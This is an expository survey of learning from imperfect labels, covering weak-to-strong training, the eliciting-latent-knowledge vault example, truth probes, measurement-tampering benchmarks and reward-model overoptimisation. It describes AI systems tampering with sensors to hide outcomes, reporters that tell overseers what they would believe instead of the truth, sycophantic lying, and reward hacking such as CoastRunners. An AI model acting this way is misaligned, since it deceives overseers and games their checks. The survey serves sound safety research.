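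In the most extreme test, each question included a sentence stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. That sentence is a shortcut feature that predicts the proxy label perfectly, like the order number in the first section. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

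If students inherit only some errors, a team choosing between supervisors needs to know which errors those are. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that fit a weighted sum of fixed features by least squares. With enough pseudolabels, such a student's average squared error is

A + (average square of the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent),

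where A is the error it would have with correct labels. The rest of the supervisor's error disappears.

A less accurate supervisor can be the better one for a particular student. In a hypothetical example, a student model predicts house prices from floor area alone. One supervisor has an average squared error of 5, all of it from misjudging streets in a way unrelated to floor area. These mistakes average out at every floor area, so training on this supervisor's labels adds nothing to the student's error. A second supervisor has an average squared error of only 3, but it consistently overrates large houses and underrates small ones in proportion to their area. The student can learn this pattern, so training on these labels adds 3 to its error. A student that also used the street as an input could learn the first supervisor's mistakes too.

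Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In a simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure.

Unlabelled data is not enough to make the choice. In another of their examples, the inputs and two supervisors' predictions are the same in two possible worlds, but the true answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's predictions does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Measuring how often supervisors agree, as Snorkel's label model does, does not remove this problem, because a supervisor's accuracy is not the same as its value to a particular student.

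A modest number of clean labels can help a great deal, because choosing the best weights for combining m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown numbers, however many features the student has. The expected loss from estimating them with n clean labels shrinks in proportion to (m − 1)/n. These results cover linear students, and all the experiments use synthetic data. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value diverge in practice.

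### Learning more than the supervisor, then losing it

A student can filter out its supervisor's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes how it can also learn something the supervisor had not learned.

In their mathematical model, images contain easy signs of the right answer, hard signs or both. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy sign and the tail a hard one. The supervisor, a simple linear network, learns the easy signs, so it labels images with both kinds correctly but can only guess when an image has hard signs alone. The student, a more flexible network, learns the hard signs from the images with both kinds and can then recognise them in images where the supervisor could only guess.

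Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student at some early point in training gives the true answer for every training image, including those the supervisor mislabelled. In a simulation they ran with 20,000 training images and a supervisor that was 85% accurate, the student became almost perfect and then got worse as training continued.

They attribute the decline to the loss function, though they do not prove it. Under the log loss, each example changes the model's output with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gives to that example's label. For a student that is 99% sure of the truth, this strength is 0.01 for a correctly labelled image and 0.99 for a mislabelled one, so one wrong label counts as much as 99 right ones. As the student learns the task better, wrong labels have more influence on its remaining training relative to right ones.

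More pseudolabels therefore do not always help if training runs to the end. The simulated student finished no better than its supervisor with 75 images but clearly better with 2,000, because it could then fit the wrong labels by memorising irrelevant details of single images and keep the signs it had learned. A test on altered pictures of handwritten digits showed a similar rise and fall, with the student 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 training examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The student's results varied by one to four points between runs, so the digit test alone is weak evidence.

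### Shortcut features and mismatched data

A supervisor can also pass on a shortcut feature from its training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the background is a shortcut feature, and animals on the unusual background form a minority group. Let η_ℓ be the minority group's share of the supervisor's labelled training data, and η_u its share of the data that the supervisor labels for the student.

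Their theory concerns regression, in which the model predicts a number. It assumes that both models could learn the task perfectly with unlimited correct labels, so the supervisor's errors come from having too few. The result is simplest when the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited pseudolabels. In common units, the expected errors are then

supervisor: p + (η_t − η_ℓ)² M

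student: 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² M.

Here η_t is the minority's share of the test data, and M measures how clearly the supervisor's features separate the two groups. The number p is one plus the number of background features the supervisor uses, so it is at least 2.

Suppose p is 2, M is 20, the supervisor's data is 40% minority and the test data is 50%. The supervisor's error is 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.2. If the student's data is also 40% minority, its error is 1.0, less than half the supervisor's. If its data is only 10% minority, its error is 1 + 0.09 × 20 = 2.8, higher than the supervisor's. Collecting more pseudolabels with the same mix would not help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited number of them.

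The squared term arises because the supervisor's predictions are most reliable for the mix of groups it trained on, just as a fitted line is most reliable near the middle of its data. The student cannot reproduce errors that depend on the supervisor's background features, so it averages over them. The remaining error depends on the mix of groups in the student's own data and is smallest when that mix matches the supervisor's. If the two models represent the background in similar ways, the best value of η_u can differ from η_ℓ.

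Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets, using several pairs of models and training only their final layers. One dataset, Waterbirds, involves classifying birds in photos where the background usually matches the type of bird. As the students' data became more balanced, their gain over the supervisor grew if the supervisor had trained on balanced groups, but shrank if it had trained on the original, unbalanced ones. In the second case the supervisor stayed the same, so the smaller gain means the students became less accurate.

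This result runs against the usual advice to add the missing kinds of example. Doing so for TACRED greatly reduced reliance on a shortcut, but people had labelled those examples correctly. Here, a supervisor that has seen few minority examples labels the extra ones.

### Retraining on confident examples

To repair the problem without knowing which group an image belongs to, Liu and colleagues train the student a second time. They keep only the images on which the student is most confident after the first round, with their original pseudolabels. They also replace the log loss with the *generalised cross-entropy*,

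(1 − f^q) / q,

where f is the probability the student gives to the pseudolabel and q is a number between 0 and 1. With q = 0.5, the penalty can never exceed 2, whereas the log loss has no upper limit. This weakens the pull of a wrong label that the student confidently rejects.

In the two mismatched settings, where only the supervisor's data or only the student's data was balanced, the method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, models and setting. The table shows the improvement over a student trained once in the ordinary way.

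| Dataset | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ (faces) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO (cats and dogs) | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 (objects) | 11.7% | not defined |

Selecting examples mattered most when the supervisor's data was unbalanced and the student's was balanced. On Waterbirds in that setting, using all the images in the second round instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while going back to the log loss lowered it by 1.0. The confident subset tends to leave out minority images, which brings the student's mix closer to the supervisor's and should help according to the theory. The method may therefore work by discarding unreliable minority labels rather than by teaching the student much about the minority.

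### Predicting which labels are right

Researchers can use either the student's confidence or the supervisor's to choose which pseudolabels to keep. Burns and colleagues found that using the supervisor's confidence helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead train a small network to predict whether an answer is correct from the supervisor's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it finishes the answer. This network, called a *trust function*, learns from a labelled dataset and then scores the supervisor's answers on a different one. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

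The table compares this with training on the same number of pseudolabels chosen without regard to trust, and with training on the same number of correct labels. The models come from two open language model families, OLMo2 and Qwen3, and the figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
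| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B (4.3) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

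The first row also shows that PGR can be high even when training adds little. With unfiltered labels, the student's PGR is (74.7 − 43.1)/(81.2 − 43.1), or 83%, but it would have been 81% before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure recovery from the untrained student's score, which gives 12% for unfiltered labels and 96% for trusted ones, so their figures are not comparable with those of Burns and colleagues.

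In the last row, the student trained on trusted labels from a supervisor that solves 7% of puzzles beat the student trained on correct labels, mostly because of which puzzles each one saw. About 95% of the trusted moves matched the official answers, and replacing the others with the official answers changed the student's score only from 44.1% to 43.6%. The student with correct labels had trained on an unselected set of puzzles. The trust function tends to select easier puzzles, but difficulty alone does not explain the advantage, because matching their difficulty without filtering for correct labels gave only 35.9%.

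Cleaner labels also helped when each student became the next supervisor. A chain from Qwen3-0.6B up to Qwen3-14B reached 48.2% on chess puzzles with filtering and 39.1% without it. The models described earlier that trained on their own labels often accumulated errors from round to round, and filtering seems to have limited this here.

The method depends on having correct labels for some related task. A trust function trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked on others, but it became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. Filtering can also leave a wide gap, as it did for OLMo2 on chess. If the supervisor is right only about a certain kind of puzzle, selecting its best answers cannot provide correct examples of other kinds.

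### Small models as stand-ins for people

These experiments are less informative about human supervision if people's errors are easier for a model to learn than a small model's errors, and Burns and colleagues expect that they are. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they have good features for predicting what people think. Their training does much less to teach them the habits of a particular small network. A strong model trained on human labels could therefore learn to predict what the evaluator believes, even where the evaluator is wrong.

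Larger students copy fewer of their supervisor's errors, but this may not hold when the supervisor is a person, because a larger model might be better at imitating people even if it is worse at imitating a small network. If so, the benefit of a stronger student could shrink, since almost all of it disappeared in the test that made imitation easy by putting the supervisor's opinion into the question.

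Weak models and human labellers also make errors for different reasons. Burns and colleagues trained their weak supervisors on correct labels, so the supervisors' remaining mistakes mostly reflect limited ability. Human labellers can share a misconception or consistently apply the wrong definition, as many radiologists apparently did with the word "normal", and a student model could learn such an error as a rule.

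Another difference is that the student's general training probably included people's correct answers to many of the test questions or to similar ones, so the weak labels only had to draw out knowledge that better sources had supplied. A model that goes beyond human ability will have no such examples. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students were trained without labels before they received the weak ones and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. But they only had to sort pictures into familiar categories, which people do easily.

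Some of the repairs would not transfer directly to human supervisors either. A trust function uses the supervisor's activations, which are not available for a person, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. Burns and colleagues propose testing whether small models are a good stand-in for human supervisors by having third-graders supervise the strongest available models. If the strong models copied the third-graders' errors much more than they copy small models' errors, results from model supervisors would be too optimistic.

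## Human beliefs and sensor readings as labels for the truth

The previous section used small models in place of human supervisors. When people supply the labels themselves, each label records what a person believes, and people can base their beliefs only on what they see. If someone tapes a photograph of an empty corridor over a camera lens, people watching the feed will label the corridor empty even when someone is in it.

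A model may have better information. If it correctly predicts the camera image that the photograph will produce, its internal computation probably represents the photograph. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such information truthfully, even where people can't check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center.

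### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an AI system that controls the machines in a vault holding a diamond, while people watch through a camera. The system's *predictor* takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage that model scores highest. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so one that makes the camera show the diamond in place while a thief takes it can score as well as one that stops the thief.

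Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a component that receives the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The intended concept Y is whether the diamond is there, and the proxy label Ỹ is a person's answer after seeing the actions and the footage. To keep the labels accurate, the designers train the reporter only on cases that people can fully understand.

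Two very different reporters would do equally well on this data. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and footage.

| Situation | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the room | Yes | "Yes, it's there" | "Yes, it's there" |
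| A thief takes it in plain view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after clumsy tampering with the camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could notice | No | "No" | "Yes, it's there" |

As in TACRED, every training label can be correct while the training set lacks the examples that would expose the wrong solution. Annotators could have labeled those examples correctly for TACRED, but here people would label them wrongly, so adding them would favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training videos, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,950.

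### Two training strategies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed strategy by looking for a conceivable situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. They consider the strategy a failure if they find one, because they want a method that works however the predictor represents the world. Their counterexamples therefore show that a strategy could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

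One way to get better labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observers consider flaws 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nothing is wrong. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that imitates the observers gets this example wrong.

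The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100 flaws. It matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it still gives the wrong answer if the system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows. Having AI assistants teach the operator more physics would help, but the predictor might still learn things that the assistants could not explain with a similar amount of computation.

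Another strategy keeps the same labels but adds a penalty for complexity to the training loss. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas the direct translator only needs rules for finding a few human concepts in the predictor. The penalty should therefore favour the direct translator.

This works only while the predictor is fairly simple. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, a translator can find the diamond by checking the points one by one. If it represents the room only as atoms or fields, the rules that connect those to "diamond" and "room" may be very long. The human model stays the same size as the predictor grows, so translation could eventually become more complex than simulating the human, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

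*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even when all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, developers train a model to answer questions about weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers never observe whether the sun was shining, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. The theorem doesn't give the probability of failure, and it doesn't rule out methods that use a model's internal activations.

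### Contrast-consistent search

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes another model's activations as input, and a *truth probe* uses them to predict whether a statement is true. Training a truth probe usually requires statements that people have labelled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains one without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

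For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the method creates one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and records the language model's activations for each. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

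(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises hedging, since otherwise a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. The loss is zero only when the probabilities are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so it does not determine which end of the scale means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose the interpretation that gave the higher accuracy.

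The method was tested on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, reading comprehension and common sense. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five language models. The average excludes a sixth model because its training had included most of the datasets.

| Language model | Model's own answers | CCS | Probe trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
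| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS was four points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, though T5 alone accounts for more than half of that gain. Burns and colleagues also ran a more relevant test, which checked whether CCS still works when a model's answers are wrong. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt to encourage the models to keep answering wrongly. Most of the models were barely affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was designed to achieve this result, but the result comes from a single model.

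### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

(h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

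which is as low as the loss can go. The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training will find them. Which one it finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points to the same weakness: after CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this by testing Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla on film reviews. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at identifying the sentiment of the review, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

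In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and said, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment, much as a human simulator would. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

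A third version avoids this problem because it never states Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The task was to classify texts by topic, and the prompt included examples in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the answer Alice would have given. The other two unsupervised methods still mostly gave the correct answer.

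An ordinary probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments. So the activations contained the right answer, but the unsupervised methods failed to select it.

### Probes on models trained to err

If people can label easy questions correctly, they can train a probe on those and apply it to hard ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models trained to give wrong answers in some contexts. The models answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and followed a faulty rule when the name "Bob" did. For example, Bob's rule for film and product reviews counts a review as positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. The researchers produced 96 such models from eight language models and 12 datasets.

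The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, using the easiest quarter of the questions, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The model's output matches the correct answer in Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to detect either, but the two differ in Bob's prompts. As in the X-ray studies, they scored the probes by AUC, for which 0.5 is chance.

A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers had an AUC of 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts had 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

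CCS recovered 54% when it used Alice's easy questions and only 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Adding the hard questions made the results worse, even though the main reason to use an unsupervised method is that it can learn from questions nobody can label.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as the best probe on Alice's easy questions. This rule requires no labels for Bob's questions.

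*Did you lie?* (2026) cites a general objection to tests of this kind: models trained to give false answers may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to contradict. Results from Mallen and colleagues partly answer this objection. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts had almost the same AUC as one in Alice's, so the models still represented the truth when they gave Bob's answers. But half of the models' training rewarded correct answers to the same kind of question. Training only on the beliefs of mistaken people would have done less to make a model represent the truth separately from those beliefs.

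### Several sensors for one outcome

Designers can also install more sensors. Someone who wants to hide a theft then has to falsify all the readings, but if they succeed, the agreement between the sensors is misleading, as it is when hand-written rules share a mistake. In *measurement tampering*, a system manipulates several measurements so that they all indicate an outcome it has not achieved.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for this task. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome, which the detector never receives. On a small *trusted* set, the measurements always match the outcome. A larger *untrusted* set includes some *fake positives*, examples in which every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. Detectors are scored by their AUC for telling real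 positives from fake ones.

| Dataset | Measurements | True outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A program's readings of the vault's maximum shine and hardness, and its printed contents | The program leaves the diamond in the vault |
| Stories | What an auditor would learn from a bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | The AI in the story makes its target profit |
| Edited text | Whether the text has positive emotions, predictions and film references after editing | The original text meets the condition for adding them |
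| Functions | Whether a piece of code passes each test | The code is correct |

The simplest method is to train a model on the trusted set and apply it to the rest, in the hope that it has learned to detect the outcome and not the measurements. A more successful method uses examples in which the measurements disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. A probe is trained to distinguish these examples from trusted ones, then used to look for signs of tampering in examples where all the measurements are positive.

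On the diamond programs, this probe and three other techniques clearly beat the simple methods. On the stories, the probe was the best technique but did far worse than a model trained on the true outcomes, which was almost perfect. Some of the simple methods did worse than chance on the stories, ranking fake positives above real ones. On edited text, the probe helped but again fell well short. On functions, no technique did much better than the simple methods, partly because the model was poor at predicting even the test results.

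The techniques therefore did best on the diamond programs, which Roger and colleagues consider their least realistic dataset. The probe also depends on finding tampering attempts that fooled only some of the sensors. A system that always fooled all of them would leave no such examples to train on.

### From easy questions to hard ones

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined how far truth probes transfer. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on harder statements about the same kind of fact. In the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes also worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and". In some early layers, they classified nearly all true negated statements as false and nearly all false ones as true, so they had learned something about the form of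 the sentence.

The probes failed when the model had to count. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about the right answer that the first probe missed. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three, but this result is harder to interpret because a small model may not have computed the answers to the longer sums. Harder statements were also longer, and the largest of the four models had only 9 billion parameters.

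Other studies find partial transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple facts worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well on some topics with "or". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that such results are mixed because models have both general and domain-specific representations of truth. It also finds that post-training, the stage after a language model's general training, further separates sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) from other kinds of falsehood. A probe trained on factual errors could therefore miss sycophantic lying, the failure that matters most for a human simulator.

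Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets are too favourable. Truth is often the most prominent feature in them, true and false answers are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They tested both unsupervised methods and methods trained on easy questions, and none did reliably well on any of the three problems. Combining methods only partly helped.

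Reported scores can also be too high because of coding errors. *Did you lie?* repeated an earlier study in which probes caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. After correcting an error in how the released code set the threshold, it found that the probes caught 73.2%. Simpler methods can also compete with probes. For language models that censor certain topics, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that asking the same model to classify its own answer detected lies well, and that probes were an alternative that needed less computation.

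*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different way to get from easy questions to hard ones. It trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, tells the model how good the current evaluator is, and then asks for answers suited to an ideal one. The model must still extend a pattern beyond the evaluators it trained with. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that such a step is difficult to confirm because results on the easier task show only how the model behaves on that task, and checking the transfer requires being able to evaluate the harder one.

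### Whether truthful reporting is the simpler solution

If training data can't separate the two reporters, the result depends on which one is easier to find in training. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that this is the direct translator, because it can reuse what the predictor has already worked out about events in the vault, whereas the human simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would. A penalty on computation time might therefore favour the translator. Its advantage could grow as predictors become more capable and draw conclusions that would take a lot of computation to reach any other way.

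This argument works only if the training questions are hard enough. If a person's reasoning about them is quick to simulate, a translator that has to search a very large predictor could be slower than simulating the person. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive than their others, because a cleverly chosen dataset might avoid it. When they wrote, Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that some solution works in every case.

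*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, argues that a reporter may be much simpler if it reasons from the evidence as a human would than if it has found the correct way to extract answers from the predictor. According to the post, people who think the reporter wants to look good to humans misunderstand the problem.

Making answers depend on the predictor's internal state does not solve this. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses that state only as a random seed, to pick among the situations a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers therefore change with the predictor's state but don't depend on what the state represents.

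Farquhar and colleagues also argue that language models have probably learned to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A language model may therefore already contain most of a human simulator, so the argument that learning the simulator would require building a whole model of human reasoning is much weaker.

The best opposing evidence comes from Mallen and colleagues, whose probes recovered more of the truth in more capable models. But their probes only had to separate the truth from Bob's answers, which follow rules as crude as checking a list of positive words. An informed person's beliefs would match the truth far more often than Bob's answers do, and language models get much more training in predicting such beliefs.

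## Reward models and specification gaming

In most of the earlier cases, the model only makes predictions. An extractor that treats "director of" as "founded" adds false facts, and how many depends on how often that phrase occurs. The damage can be greater when a second system optimizes the first one's score, because it can find whatever the first one overrates and produce more of it.

*Specification gaming*, also called *reward hacking*, is behaviour that satisfies a stated objective without achieving what its designers intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, which involves no learned labels. An agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers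 assumed a high score would reflect good racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains the points as a *shaping reward*, which rewards an agent on the way to its goal to make learning easier. Such rewards are safe if they depend only on the change in some measure of progress, because a loop back to the same place then earns nothing overall. CoastRunners pays for every hit, so circling was the best policy under its scoring, and a better learning algorithm would not have helped. (A *policy* is an agent's way of choosing actions.)

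*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure, in which the reward is correct but the agent can learn more than one goal from the same training. In one experiment, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. As in TACRED, the training examples had no cases that would distinguish two solutions. This failure shows up in the reward once someone moves the coin, whereas the score in CoastRunners stays high however long the boat circles.

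### Scores learned from comparisons

No game score exists for a helpful answer, so developers train a reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The intended concept Y is which answer is better, and the proxy label Ỹ is which one the person chose. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and under the usual Bradley–Terry model the probability that people prefer the first answer is

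1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Developers then optimise a language model against these scores. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more common.

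In this second stage, a label error too rare to noticeably affect a classifier's accuracy can determine most of what users see. Suppose a reward model judges 999 answers in 1,000 correctly but rates the remaining one, a bad answer, above all the others. Someone who checked its ratings of 500 random answers would probably find no errors. Best-of-10 sampling would return a bad answer about 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 would return one about 63% of the time.

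### A gold model in place of people

Measuring this effect with human judges would require a great many comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

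They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of how much more probable the optimised model's answers are than they were under the starting model. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n−1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

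The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues call the stage in which the gold score falls *overoptimisation*. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βd.

With illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, with a height of 1.25. The table shows how many answers the system must sample to reach that peak and to go past it.

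| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain comes from the first hundred answers, and losing all of it through sampling alone would take an impractically large number. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step adds to the changes made by the previous ones.

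The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The formulas describe averages over many prompts. For a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the selected answers were much more erratic:

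| Answers sampled | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored a tornado above the right answer. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it too is an imperfect proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their curves measure the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and human intent. As an example of the second gap, they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

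### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that number, the reward models predicted choices barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons changed almost nothing, while using 8,000 different ones gave a clear improvement.

In a comparison of only two model sizes, the larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

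Developers commonly try to keep the language model close to its starting point by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty served only to stop training early. At any given divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Collecting new comparisons during training is more promising. Suppose developers split a run of total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is k times the gain from a distance of d/k, or

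d(α − β log d + β log k).

The last term is the benefit, which grows with the distance and the number of rounds. The constants might change in practice, and Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

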